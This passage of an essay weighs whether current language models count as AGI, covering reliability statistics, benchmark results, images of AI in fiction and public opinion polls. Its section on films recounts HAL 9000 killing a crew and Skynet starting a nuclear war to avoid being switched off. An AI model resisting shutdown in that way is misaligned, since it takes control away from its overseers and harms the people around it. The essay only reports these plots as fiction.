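In their reply, Quattrociocchi and his co-authors say that Chen's group has weakened the term AGI, which they say originally meant flexible competence that holds up in unfamiliar situations and carries over from one kind of problem to another. They do not claim that AGI has to be perfect. They are partly right about the history. The researchers around Goertzel did want to get away from programs that could do only one thing, but Gubrud, who used the phrase first, was thinking of machines that could run mines and plan battles. Legg and Hutter, whom the reply cites, support it only in part. An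 agent scores higher on their formula if it succeeds across many environments, which is close to robustness in the reply's sense. Within any one environment, though, the formula counts the average reward. If an agent wins 97 games out of 100 and each win is worth 1, it scores 0.97 there, with no further deduction for being undependable.

Both camps agree that a machine can make mistakes and still be AGI, so explaining this would not win over Quattrociocchi, Capraro or Marcus.

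### Judging a mind by what it does

We can't look inside other people's heads, so we infer their intelligence from how they talk, behave and solve problems. Chen's group argue that we should judge machines' intelligence the same way.

Quattrociocchi and his co-authors object that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. They cite a classic 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including ones they had never seen. Few would credit the pigeons with abstract thought. They also describe a comparison in which LLMs and human evaluators judged the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The verdicts often matched, but when the evidence was thin or contradictory, the people lowered their confidence or declined to judge, while the models still answered confidently.

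This second example doesn't quite support the conclusion they draw from it, because the researchers found the difference by observing enough of the models' behaviour in the hard cases. That is a reason to want better tests, which Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also wanted. They distinguished critics who say that a system must be built in a certain way from critics who say that a system built any other way won't work, and thought that a test could settle only the second objection.

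The philosopher Tim Maudlin made the more basic objection in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. He describes a giant table that lists a suitable reply to every possible conversation. A machine that merely looked up its replies would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin concludes that how an output came about is legitimate evidence of intelligence. If we know that a speaker has an ordinary human brain and isn't cheating with a phone, we have good reason to infer intelligence, and we lack that reason with a computer. Vannacci, in *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, which summarises a letter to *Nature*, similarly denies that the human mind and an LLM are directly comparable.

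The table shows that passing a typed test doesn't logically guarantee intelligence, but it is less clear what this implies about LLMs. The table could not exist in practice because it would be larger than the visible universe, and LLMs solve problems that were not in their training text. No one understands LLMs the way a programmer would understand the table. Bergen told Johnson that researchers have built very capable systems without knowing why their methods worked.

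### Three tiers of evidence

Chen's group think that no single test is decisive, so they sort the evidence into three tiers of increasing difficulty:

- **Turing-test level** means basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **Expert level** means gold medals at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level** means revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people ever make.

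They held that the best LLMs had reached the first two tiers, and that we credit ordinary people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. In March 2025, other researchers at the University of California San Diego tested the lowest tier directly with a Turing test, in which judges chat by text and decide who is human. The judges picked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, as the human 73 percent of the time, much more often than they picked the actual humans.

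Quattrociocchi and his co-authors reply that tests isolate particular skills, and that developers can train a model for the test. Judges in the Turing test are easy to fool, and a chatbot called Eugene Goostman reportedly passed the test years earlier with superficial tricks. They also cite a study of medical benchmarks in which models kept answering correctly without key inputs but became unstable when the questions changed slightly. This suggests that the models were recognising the questions more than reasoning about the patient. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had made a similar concession in 2023, noting that a person who passes a law exam can usually do related legal work, while a model that passes may have been trained specifically for that kind of question.

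The reply also cites economic evidence, including an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. This evidence is weaker because companies may be slow to adopt a capable system, and because Chen's group regard profitability as a possible result of general intelligence, not part of it. The estimate also dates from 2025, before the current models existed.

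### Hallucination, bodies and goals

Chen's group also discuss particular faults that critics find in LLMs, the best known of which is hallucination, the tendency to state false things fluently and confidently. They reply that hallucination is becoming rarer, and that people also have false memories and defend them with conviction. People do make things up. In a human trial for the benchmark Humanity's First Exam, three out of four participants named a real treaty when asked about an event that had never happened.

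Two commenters on Daily Nous thought that this missed why the machine's errors are troubling. Elisa Freschi argued that LLMs make completely different types of mistakes from people. The other pointed out that a philosophy professor can say roughly where their knowledge ends, so others know when to be careful. If models can't do that, users can't tell which answers to check. There is little evidence on whether models can. Researchers who studied wrong answers to Humanity's First Exam found that Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39 percent of the failures examined, Google's in 14 percent and OpenAI's in 7 percent. But they didn't examine right answers in the same way, so it is unclear whether the models hedged more when they were wrong.

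A second objection is that LLMs have no body. Chen's group answer that we would call an alien intelligent even if it only ever spoke to us by radio, and that paralysis did not make Stephen Hawking less intelligent. Will Conner, commenting on Daily Nous, found the Hawking example unfair because Hawking had a body and acted on the world through it. He thinks the serious version of the objection is that a general intelligence must respond to feedback from its surroundings and adapt. Daniel Story noticed a tension between the group's argument and the definition of AGI in their *Nature* comment, which is a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. If controlling one's movements is such a task, it is odd to dismiss the demand for it as a bias towards human beings. Chen's group could avoid this tension by limiting the definition to non-physical tasks, as Morris and colleagues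 do.

The third is that LLMs don't set their own goals. Even coding agents generally start work only when a user gives them a task. Chen's group accept this, but they compare an LLM to the Oracle of Delphi, which spoke only when consulted and could still count as intelligent. Quattrociocchi's group consider "autonomous goal-directed behavior" part of the original standard and say that current systems lack persistent goals. Legg and Hutter's formula supports this view only in part. The agent must pursue reward over time, so an oracle that never acts would do badly in most environments. But the environment supplies the reward, so the agent never has to decide what is worth wanting. Conner goes further and asks that a general intelligence form new goals in response to new situations. Hardly anyone would say that an employee who only did what the manager asked lacked general intelligence, but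 such an employee can usually form goals, even if they don't pursue them at work.

### What has changed since February 2026

The exchange took place early in the year, and some of its examples are already out of date. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors played down LLMs' first solutions to open mathematical problems, which they thought the models had found by quickly searching through existing techniques and recombining them. The problems came from a long list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and some had stayed open because few people had worked on them.

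More recent results concern famous problems. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) mentions computer-checked progress with AI on the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize problem about the equations of fluid flow, and a computer-checked proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in November. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the original Riemann hypothesis since 1859. In mathematics, at least, AI now seems to have reached the superhuman tier, which Chen's group did not claim for it in February.

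AI models are also getting better at basic tasks they used to get wrong. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig conceded that models made mistakes in simple arithmetic, but the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested averaged 98 percent on elementary questions about numbers and symbols, without a calculator.

The reply's objection about unfamiliar situations has held up better. In 8 percent of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues analysed, a model had either solved the well-known version of a puzzle, missing a changed detail, or accepted a false premise in the question. Long tasks also remain difficult, and GPT-6 Astra finishes only about half of those that take 12 hours. Proving a famous theorem therefore doesn't show that a system can do an ordinary day's work unsupervised.

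### Infallible and reliable

Alan Turing discussed the demand for a perfect machine as early as 1947, in a lecture to the London Mathematical Society about the Automatic Computing Engine, a computer he had designed. The text is in *The Essential Turing* (2004). Mathematicians had recently proved that, for certain systems of logic, no machine can correctly sort every formula into provable and unprovable. A machine that attempts this and never gives a wrong answer must sometimes give no answer. A human mathematician, however, would look for new methods and ought to reach a decision eventually. Some people took this to show that machines could not be intelligent.

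Turing asked for "fair play" for the machine, which could sometimes give a wrong answer instead of no answer. Human mathematicians also blunder when they try out new techniques, and we give them another chance, but "the machine would probably be allowed no mercy." He concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent." The theorems behind this conclusion do not address how intelligent a machine can be if it makes no claim to be infallible.

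Turing thought a machine has to risk being wrong if it is to tackle questions for which no guaranteed method exists. He also made Chen's point about universal mastery, remarking that no man adds very much to the body of knowledge and asking why we should expect more of a machine. He guessed that people would forgive a machine less readily than a person, which experiments on reactions to machine errors can test.

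A general machine must still be reliable, meaning that it is wrong rarely enough for the use at hand. An agent's reliability depends heavily on how many steps the job has. If each step succeeds 99 percent of the time and a single mistake ruins the job, the chance of success is about 98 percent for a job with two steps (0.99 × 0.99) and about 37 percent for a job with 100 steps (0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times).

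| Success at each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Someone testing AI systems on single questions would hardly notice the difference between 99 and 99.9 percent accuracy. But on a task with 100 steps, an agent with 99 percent accuracy per step will usually fail and one with 99.9 percent will usually succeed, though neither is infallible.

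The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the agent never notices them, but real agents can catch and repair some of their mistakes. If an agent makes a mistake at one step in 100 and repairs nine out of ten, only one step in 1,000 is left with a mistake, and the agent's chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37 to 90 percent.

Humanity's First Exam measures the gap between answering a question correctly once and doing so consistently. Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. They arranged 544 of them in 136 groups of four near-identical versions and put each question to each model six times. From the results they calculated how often a model would answer all four versions correctly on four tries each, or 16 times in a row. The last column of the table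 below instead raises the single-try score to the 16th power, as if errors occurred at random.

| Model | One try | All 16 tries | All 16 if errors were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% | 1% |

The five best models scored between 96 and 98 percent on one try but averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right on all 16 tries. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 is less than 7 points on one try but more than 29 points when all 16 must be right.

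Even so, every model did much better than it would have if its errors had fallen at random. Errors cluster on particular questions, which a model may get wrong on all six attempts. This is less worrying if users can predict those questions, and to some extent they can, because 73 percent of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures. But a model that failed one question was only slightly more likely to fail near-identical ones. In one group of four such questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one and mostly got the other three right.

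Four people tried the original question from each group and were right 90.8 percent of the time, lower than the single-try score of every model in the top dozen. If their mistakes were random, they would get 16 such questions right in a row only about 21 percent of the time, though nobody tested this. They had only pen and paper, but the questions were the easy ones, because Kelly and colleagues had removed any that fewer than three of the four people solved. The researchers had also kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models got wrong, so the exam exaggerates how often models fail at everyday requests.

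Chen's group define AGI by what a system *can* do. In these results, all 18 models got at least one answer right on nearly every group of questions, so they evidently can do these tasks. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors instead require a system to do them dependably, including when the wording changes. Chen's group complain that industry demands "perfect reliability", but that is a stricter standard than their critics hold. We would not say that a careless accountant lacked general intelligence, which favours Chen. But we would begin to doubt the general intelligence of an accountant who sometimes miscounted four mugs on a table and couldn't say when it was likely to happen.

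Engineers already use standards that are demanding but allow some errors. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure an agent's consistency separately from its success rate. They check whether repeating a task produces the same result by a similar route and at about the same cost. An agent that failed every time would be perfectly consistent in its results, so a buyer needs to know both figures. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends that testers set the minimum acceptable results before testing and repeat the tests more often where a mistake would do more harm. It also recommends recording how serious the errors are and how well the agent recovers from them, which assumes that some errors will occur.

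## Images of machine minds in fiction, religion and politics

The famous thinking machines in films constantly go wrong. Most are far more powerful than people, as premise 2 requires, and some have a reputation for never making mistakes, which the plot proves false. If these machines never went wrong, someone who learned about thinking machines from films might not accept one that goes wrong once in a thousand steps, as an engineer can.

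### Machines in films

HAL 9000, the computer in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), controls a spaceship, plays chess with the crew and chats as easily as they do. It tells a television interviewer that computers of its series are "foolproof and incapable of error", then predicts that a part of the ship's antenna is about to fail. The astronauts find nothing wrong with the part, and an identical computer on Earth concludes that HAL is mistaken, but HAL blames human error. When it learns by reading the astronauts' lips that they may disconnect it, it kills everyone on board but one, because it wants to survive and thinks the mission too important to leave to people. The sequel attributes the breakdown to HAL's orders to hide the mission's purpose from the crew.

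HAL fits premise 2 better than any other famous machine, because it claims to be infallible. The plot depends on that claim being false. HAL is obviously still intelligent after its mistake about the antenna, so a viewer has no reason to conclude that a machine must be free of error to be intelligent.

Skynet is the military computer network of the *Terminator* films, which began in 1984. It uses America's nuclear weapons to start a war against the human race. In the second film it does so because its frightened operators try to switch it off. People had trusted this machine, too, because of a "perfect operational record", which bombers flown by the same company's computers achieved before the military handed over control. The human survivors still defeat Skynet, and the robot assassins it sends back in time in the first two films both fail.

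Samantha, in Spike Jonze's *Her* (2013), is a talking operating system who chooses her name after reading a book of baby names in a fraction of a second. She sorts out her owner's email, composes music and falls in love with him. He later learns that she is talking to 8,316 other people at the same time and is in love with 641 of them. She also misjudges people, as when she persuades him to accept a woman as a stand-in for the body she lacks and the evening is a failure. She never means him any harm, but she and the other operating systems outgrow human company and leave.

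Gideon Lichfield, a former editor-in-chief of Wired, guessed in a 2025 column in the Taipei Times that the term AGI makes most people think of Samantha or Skynet, and in either case of "something science-fictional and far off." His guess supports the idea that people expect AGI to be superhuman and distant, but not that they expect it to be infallible, since neither character is. Both characters have desires, so someone who pictures either might refuse to call a chatbot AGI because it has no wishes of its own, even if it stopped making arithmetic mistakes.

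A better argument for premise 2 is that fictional machines rarely make the kind of mistake that chatbots make. HAL commits murder, but it never invents a court case. Screenwriters have little reason to write a brilliant machine that can't count the mugs on a table. Some fictional computers, such as the ship's computer in *Star Trek*, stay in the background and answer questions, nearly always correctly. Audiences could therefore come to expect a thinking machine to at least get simple things right, without expecting it to be perfect. This belief is weaker than premise 2, but it would have much the same effect on someone who catches a chatbot in a silly error.

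### Oracles and gods

Infallible machines are easier to find in older stories, where they resemble oracles. The oracle at Delphi supposedly told King Croesus that if he attacked Persia, he would destroy a great empire. His attack destroyed his own empire, so the oracle was right and Croesus had misunderstood it.

The Royal Society's 2018 report *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* describes medieval rumours that scholars such as Roger Bacon and Robert Grosseteste had made a bronze head that could answer any question. Although the head has no ambitions and can't move, the stories end in mishap and its destruction, sometimes by a terrified layperson. Their moral is that such power should not belong to mortals. Douglas Adams turned the idea into a joke in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, in which the computer Deep Thought spends seven and a half million years on the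 ultimate question and is quite sure that its answer, "forty-two", is correct.

In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live alone in underground rooms, and a vast machine supplies everything they need. They come to worship it. When it develops small faults, they complain for a while and then get used to them, until the machine finally collapses. Contrary to what premise 4 predicts, they go on believing in the machine after seeing it err.

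*Blessed by the algorithm* (Singler, 2020) cites Randall Reed's argument that people easily transfer three traits of a single god to a superintelligent AI, imagining that it can do anything, knows everything and is everywhere. Such a machine would be infallible about facts because it would know all of them. Reed also asks whether it would be good. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that intelligence and goodness can come in any combination, and his best-known example is an AI that causes disaster because its goal is to make paperclips.

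Singler's own evidence is about much more ordinary systems. She searched Twitter for the phrase "blessed by the algorithm" and found 181 tweets from September 2014 to October 2019. In some, people were pleased that a website had shown their video to a large audience, or that Spotify had chosen music they liked. The most popular, from March 2018, quoted a Lyft driver who had had a good day because the ride-hailing company's software kept sending him work. Other users complained that they had not been blessed that day.

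The "algorithm gods" in these tweets are powerful and hand out luck for reasons people can't see, but nobody seems to think they are infallible. Singler says the phrase is not at all common, and many of the tweets are jokes, so they are poor evidence of what the public believes about AI. They do suggest that people readily use religious language for a system that affects their income and that they can't inspect.

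Noreen Herzfeld, a theologian whom Singler quotes, prefers a comparison with the enchanted broom in the story of the sorcerer's apprentice. The broom carries water exactly as the apprentice told it to and floods the house because he doesn't know how to stop it. Bostrom's paperclip-maker also carries out its task without a mistake, and in both cases the harm comes from the task itself. These images combine great power with flawless execution, but people use them to warn about what to ask of a machine, not to set a standard it must meet to count as intelligent.

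### Why the machines in stories go wrong

The Royal Society report gives practical reasons why fiction has so few perfect machines. Stories need conflict, and a perfect world is dull to read about. Film studios prefer to fund films that resemble earlier successes, which has helped keep the *Terminator* series going since 1984. Journalists short of time reuse the same images, and many British news outlets illustrate articles about AI safety with the Terminator.

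Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics forbid robots to harm people, and he got his plots from the ways in which the laws fail or conflict. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, Kanta Dihal, who studies stories about AI, calls the laws "a storytelling device". She finds it slightly terrifying that a US Navy report refers to them.

The Royal Society's conclusions come from four workshops in 2017 and 2018 with more than 150 participants, including AI researchers, historians, literary scholars and journalists. The participants agreed that the usual Western portrayals give AI a human body, lean towards utopia or catastrophe, and come from a narrow group of authors. The report covers mainly Britain. It does not claim to be a systematic review, and most of its conclusions are expert opinion. The exception is a quantitative analysis of a collection of more than 100,000 film subtitles, which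 found that films about AI keep returning to control and the loss of it.

Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and identified four hopes about AI, each paired with a fear. For example, people hope that AI will free them from work and fear that it will make them redundant. In their classification, a hope turns into its paired fear if people lose control. Infallibility isn't among the hopes or fears, but this is only weak evidence against premise 2. Cave and Dihal were classifying what machines do for people and to them, and a story could take a machine's accuracy for granted without making it a hope or a fear.

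### What people in Britain had heard

Cave, Coughlan and Dihal's *Scary Robots* (2019) then asked the public about the same eight ideas. They surveyed 1,078 people in Britain through an online panel, weighted the answers to match the population, and put the questions only to those who had heard of AI. Respondents said whether they had come across each idea, and rated from 1 to 10 how likely it was to come true and how they felt about it. In the table, "likely", "excited" and "concerned" count only ratings in the three most extreme positions on the scale.

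| What AI might do | Had heard of it | Likely | Excited | Concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let us live forever | 19% | 19% | 25% | 21% |
| Make us more machine than human | 13% | 12% | 8% | 38% |
| Make daily life easier | 53% | 48% | 29% | 13% |
| Replace people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 35% | 8% | 51% |
| Become the perfect friend | 16% | 18% | 11% | 30% |
| Make us prefer machines to people | 20% | 18% | 8% | 51% |
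| Strengthen the military with smarter weapons | 30% | 42% | 17% | 34% |
| Enable computers to become more powerful than us | 44% | 30% | 7% | 45% |

The last row supports the superhuman half of premise 2. Nearly half the respondents had heard that computers might become more powerful than people, and 30 percent thought this likely, against 16 percent who thought it unlikely. But a more powerful computer isn't necessarily more accurate, and none of the eight statements mentions accuracy, so respondents could not say whether they expected AI to make mistakes.

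Respondents had more freedom in an earlier question, which asked how they would describe AI to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, 42 percent described computers doing things like learning or making decisions, which the researchers counted as a plausible definition, and 25 percent mentioned robots. Only 14 people, about 2 percent, mentioned fiction. The titles they gave were all films or television series, including Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* six times and *The Terminator* twice. People can absorb an idea from a film and forget where they got it, so films probably influenced some of the 156 answers about robots. The survey dates from before ChatGPT, when most people had never had a conversation with an AI system.

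### What Americans compare AI to

A much larger study, *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), began a few months after ChatGPT appeared. In 12 of the 16 months from May 2023 to August 2024, the researchers asked about 1,000 Americans a month to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and explain their choice. After removing answers that looked chatbot-written, they had 11,790 metaphors. They used a program to group metaphors with similar meanings, then merged the groups by hand into 20 types.

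The most common types of metaphor were a tool and a brain, at 10 percent each, followed by a search engine at 9 percent, and an assistant and a robot at 8 percent each. Genies, wizards and fortune-tellers together made up 4 percent, and gods 1 percent, or 141 people. One of the 141 wrote that AI is like a god "because It knows everything", and someone else compared it to a professor who "always has the answer." Other respondents described AI as fallible. One likened it to an uncle who is right half the time, and another to a personal assistant who is "not always perfect".

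Cheng and colleagues also used language models to score every metaphor for how human, how warm and how competent it made AI seem. Over the period, the share of metaphors that made AI seem human rose by 34 percent and the average warmth score rose by 41 percent, while the competence score fell by 8 percent even though the models were improving. The scoring is crude. It rated "It grinds my gears" as warm and "Like an imaginary friend" as cold. Such errors may cancel out over thousands of answers, but a change of 8 percent is small enough to treat with caution.

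People who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more and be more willing to use it. If a grand image of AI made people harder to please, one might expect the opposite. But the respondents were describing AI as it was at the time, so those who chose a god were probably already impressed by it, and the finding can't show what people would demand of a future machine.

Some of the humbler metaphors may matter more for premise 2 than the images of gods. One respondent compared AI to a very smart scientific calculator that still needs the right input. People rightly expect a calculator to be infallible, and anyone who expects the same of a chatbot may have learned to do so by using ordinary computers rather than from fictional ones such as HAL. If so, telling people that AGI is not like the films would do little to change that expectation.

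### Stories in other countries

Japanese fiction also tends to give AI a body, but the Royal Society report finds that it portrays the machine as a friend or a tool more often than Western fiction does. The British press uses the Terminator, whereas the usual Japanese figure is Doraemon, a podgy blue robot cat who travels back from the future to help a hapless schoolboy. Mighty Atom, known in English as Astro Boy, was the friendly hero of a comic that ran from 1952 to 1968. Neither character is perfect, and Doraemon's gadgets regularly get the boy into more trouble.

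News coverage of AI also differs between countries. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) describes a comparison of 27 Chinese and 30 American newspaper articles about AlphaGo, the program that in 2016 defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. The Chinese articles more often presented the program as no threat. The paper also describes a survey of more than 10,000 people in eight countries. Respondents in the United States, Canada and Australia were mostly worried about AI, those in India, Brazil and Nigeria were more excited, and South Koreans stressed its usefulness.

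If frightening or exaggerated films made people resist the term AGI, people who grew up with gentler stories should resist it less, but none of this research tests that. Countries also differ in wealth, government and press freedom, any of which could explain their different attitudes. Huxiu's essay on why "we" still refuse to call GPT-6 AGI was written for Chinese readers, so the reluctance exists in at least one country where newspapers treated AlphaGo as harmless.

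### First associations

Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) has the most recent evidence on whether films still dominate people's idea of AI. From 17 to 23 February 2026, Pew, an American polling organisation, asked 5,119 US adults, "What technology comes to mind when you first think of AI?" They answered in their own words, and Pew sorted the answers into categories.

| First technology that came to mind | Share of US adults |
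|---|---|
| Chatbots | 29% |
| Robots and science fiction | 8% |
| Images and videos | 7% |
| Generative AI and large language models | 6% |
| The internet or technology in general | 4% |
| A negative view of AI | 4% |
| Search engines | 3% |

Another 39 percent gave rarer answers or none. Some of the 8 percent in the second row named *The Terminator* or *2001*, but the category also includes people who just said "robots", which may mean robot vacuum cleaners. Even if all of them were thinking of films, people who thought first of a chatbot outnumbered them by more than three to one. This counts against the view that the public sees AI mainly through fiction. Since 51 percent of the respondents did not use chatbots, many people must have formed the association from news or conversation.

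A first association shows which example comes to mind most easily, not where people draw the limits of a concept. Most people asked to think of a bird will think of something like a robin, but they will still agree that a penguin is a bird. Similarly, someone who answers "ChatGPT" may still believe that a real thinking machine would be like HAL. Pew also asked for a technology, which steers people towards existing products and away from film characters.

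The bigger limitation is that Pew asked about AI, not AGI, so its result is compatible with Lichfield's guess. As "AI" has become the everyday word for chatbots, "AGI" may now call up the images that "AI" used to. Goertzel and his colleagues wanted a separate term for something more ambitious than existing AI, so it would not be surprising if listeners associated it with images from films. Only questions that name AGI can settle this, and pollsters have asked some.

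### The case for "super intelligence"

On 22 September 2026, a week before the order to federal agencies, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that all US documents would replace "artificial" with "super", which would make a superhuman image of AI the official one. Walker (2026) reports in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* that he wanted the change because "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake and it is not fake." He had already asked his followers on Truth Social, his social media site, to vote on a new name, and "superior intelligence" won at least one of the polls. In the UN speech he also rejected international control of AI, promised to encourage the technology and not "rein it in", and compared warnings that it might kill everyone to a hoax.

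Trump has a point about the word "artificial", which can mean either "made by people" or "fake", as in artificial flowers. McCarthy meant only the first. But "super" creates a bigger confusion because, as Walker points out, superintelligence already has its own meaning, and it was unclear whether Trump had it in mind. The new usage counts a customer-service chatbot as super intelligence, while the researchers' usage excludes even GPT-6 Astra because it fails so often at long tasks.

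Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, objects to the whole vocabulary, old and new, arguing that such words lead the public to worry about the wrong things and lawmakers to write bad laws. One example is "hallucination", which suggests a brief lapse in a mind that normally perceives the truth, whereas a language model produces true and false sentences by the same process of predicting text. If Sinha is right, the word has some of the effect that premise 2 attributes to films, because it makes errors look like exceptions in an otherwise sound machine.

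The argument about a shared process proves less than it seems to, however, because people also use the same memory for true and false recollections. Sinha's claim about the effect of the words is stronger, although the essay gives examples of misleading language and no measurements of its effect on readers.

Alex Cranz makes a more political complaint in The A.V. Club's *What's behind Hollywood's—and Trump's—obsession with making AI "super"* (2026). She thinks that AI companies draw attention to the technology's future so that people will overlook the harm it does now, and that "super" serves the same purpose. Her television example is the legal drama *Cupertino*, in which an AI model called Bo appears on screen as a gentle middle-aged man who wants his company to rehire its safety team to prevent an AI apocalypse. Bo is well-meaning and frightened, quite unlike HAL, but Cranz considers him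 just as far from the AI that people actually use. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) goes further and calls AGI itself a fiction, one that investors take seriously because it comes from engineers instead of novelists.

If these critics are right that inflated terms raise expectations, the renaming should make people more disappointed with chatbots, since a wrong sum looks worse from a "super" intelligence than from an artificial one. But "super" may lose its force with use. People say "smartphone" without expecting the phone to be smart, and they may come to read "super intelligence" on a government form the same way.

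## What the public knows and believes about AGI

The polls suggest that most people don't know the term "AGI" well enough to attach any meaning to it. This conflicts with premise 3, that the public takes the term to mean a superhuman, infallible machine.

### Recognition of the term

*My hobby*, a newsletter post about amateur polling, describes a survey at NeurIPS, the world's biggest gathering of AI researchers, in late 2024. It tested the writer's claim, made in an argument with friends, that half the people at the conference would not know what AGI was. The writer stopped people in the conference hall and asked what the letters stood for. Of the 38 who answered, 63 percent knew. A few of the others said "artificial generative intelligence", and one said "Amazon general intelligence".

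With a sample this small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 47 to 77 percent, even if the author had picked people at random. But many attendees evidently didn't know the term. The author also asked people on the street, and so few knew the answer that a national poll seemed pointless, because the result "would round down to 0%".

No polling company seems to have asked a national sample what AGI stands for. The closest comparison is a question about LLMs that YouGov (2026) put to 1,000 Americans in an online survey on 7 April 2026. YouGov told them that tools like ChatGPT and Claude are built on LLMs and asked what the letters stand for "without looking it up". Only 34 percent got it right and 48 percent weren't sure. Eighteen percent of baby boomers knew, compared with 60 percent of Generation Z. Even among people who use AI every day, only 41 percent knew. LLM should be the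 easier abbreviation, since it names the technology inside products that most people have tried, while AGI names something that may not exist yet.

People can understand an idea without knowing the term for it. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), an online survey of 2,519 US adults from 7 to 16 October 2025, about 47 percent had heard people say that AI can "hallucinate" and 40 percent knew what this meant, but 74 percent agreed that an AI's definitive answer might still be wrong. Many people may similarly imagine a machine that can do everything without knowing that researchers have a name for it. If so, a clearer definition of "AGI" would not correct their picture, because that picture does not come from misreading the term.

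If so few people know the term, the explanation can only apply to a minority.

### Guesses about when AGI will arrive

Pollsters can still write the term out in full and see how people react. Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) asked 1,099 US adults between May and July 2023 to guess "how many years from now" somebody would create "the first artificial general intelligence". They asked the same question about "the first human-level AI" and "the first artificial superintelligence", and deliberately defined none of the three terms. The survey, reported in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, supplemented Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS), the Sentience Institute's recurring survey of American views on AI.

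Among people who expected these kinds of AI to be developed, the median guess was two years for AGI and five for both human-level AI and superintelligence. If people understood "AGI" to mean a superhuman machine, they should have expected it at about the same time as superintelligence, not three years earlier. Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* takes the figures at face value and concludes that the typical American expects AI to become general first and to reach human and superhuman ability soon afterwards.

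Before guessing any dates, respondents were asked about banning "artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans", and 63 percent of those with an opinion were in favour. Their median guess for AGI was still only two years, even though they had just seen it mentioned together with superhuman ability. However, the phrase could also have led them to separate the two, by implying that some AGI is not smarter than humans.

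The wording may have produced the result in other ways. In everyday English, "general" often means ordinary or unspecialised, as in "general knowledge". Someone who had never seen the phrase "artificial general intelligence" might take it to mean AI for everyday purposes, and a few months after ChatGPT appeared, two years was a reasonable guess for when that would arrive. "Human-level" and "super" sound more ambitious. People who see three similar terms in one questionnaire may also assume that they refer to different things and spread out their guesses.

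Leaving out people who answered "never" could also matter. Suppose five of ten people guess 1, 2, 2, 3 and 10 years, and the other five say AGI will never happen. The median guess is two years, although half the group doesn't expect AGI at all. If the people with the grandest picture of AGI were the most likely to say "never", the medians would leave them out.

The AIMS figures are evidence against the idea that the words alone make most people think of something superhuman, though they don't prove that the public understands AGI in the researchers' modest sense. They also fit badly with the last step of the explanation, in which people conclude that AGI must be a long way off.

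An American poll by the research company Public First, apparently from about the same time, had a similar result. Respondents on average expected a "human level" AGI between 2023 and 2029, and 28 percent believed that it had already arrived. Adding "human level" pushed people towards the modest meaning, but more than a quarter still applied the label to systems that made far more mistakes than today's. The Sentience Institute ran AIMS again in 2024 and 2025, but its *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) concentrates on trust, regulation and sentience and gives no newer guesses about AGI.

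### Answers to a description

Some pollsters have described an advanced machine to people instead of naming it. The researcher who ran the NeurIPS experiment paid a commercial service to ask Americans online whether superhuman AI, which the question described, would ever be possible. In mid-2025, 25 percent thought so, and about half a year later 35 percent did. *My hobby* presents these as figures for "AGI", so at least one person who knows the field well uses "AGI" and "superhuman AI" interchangeably, as the public supposedly does.

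Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports much higher figures from a survey of 2,000 US adults conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The polling firm gave respondents long descriptions of two kinds of AI. "Expert-level AI" performs as well as skilled professionals across a wide range of tasks, such as treating patients or running a research project, and learns new skills on its own. "Superhuman AI" far exceeds the best people at virtually every cognitive task. About 75 percent thought expert-level AI would be developed, and 67 percent thought superhuman AI would be.

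That 67 percent is nearly double the 35 percent in the other poll, although both asked about a superhuman machine within a few months. Bryson Gillette had told respondents that companies including Meta and OpenAI intended to build superhuman AI. It then asked how they thought development would go, for example whether companies would press ahead with minimal safeguards or the government would step in. Those questions encourage people to imagine a project already under way, whereas the other poll asked only whether such a machine was possible. The Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, published the findings as *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The institute has an interest in people taking the prospect seriously, although that doesn't make the figures wrong.

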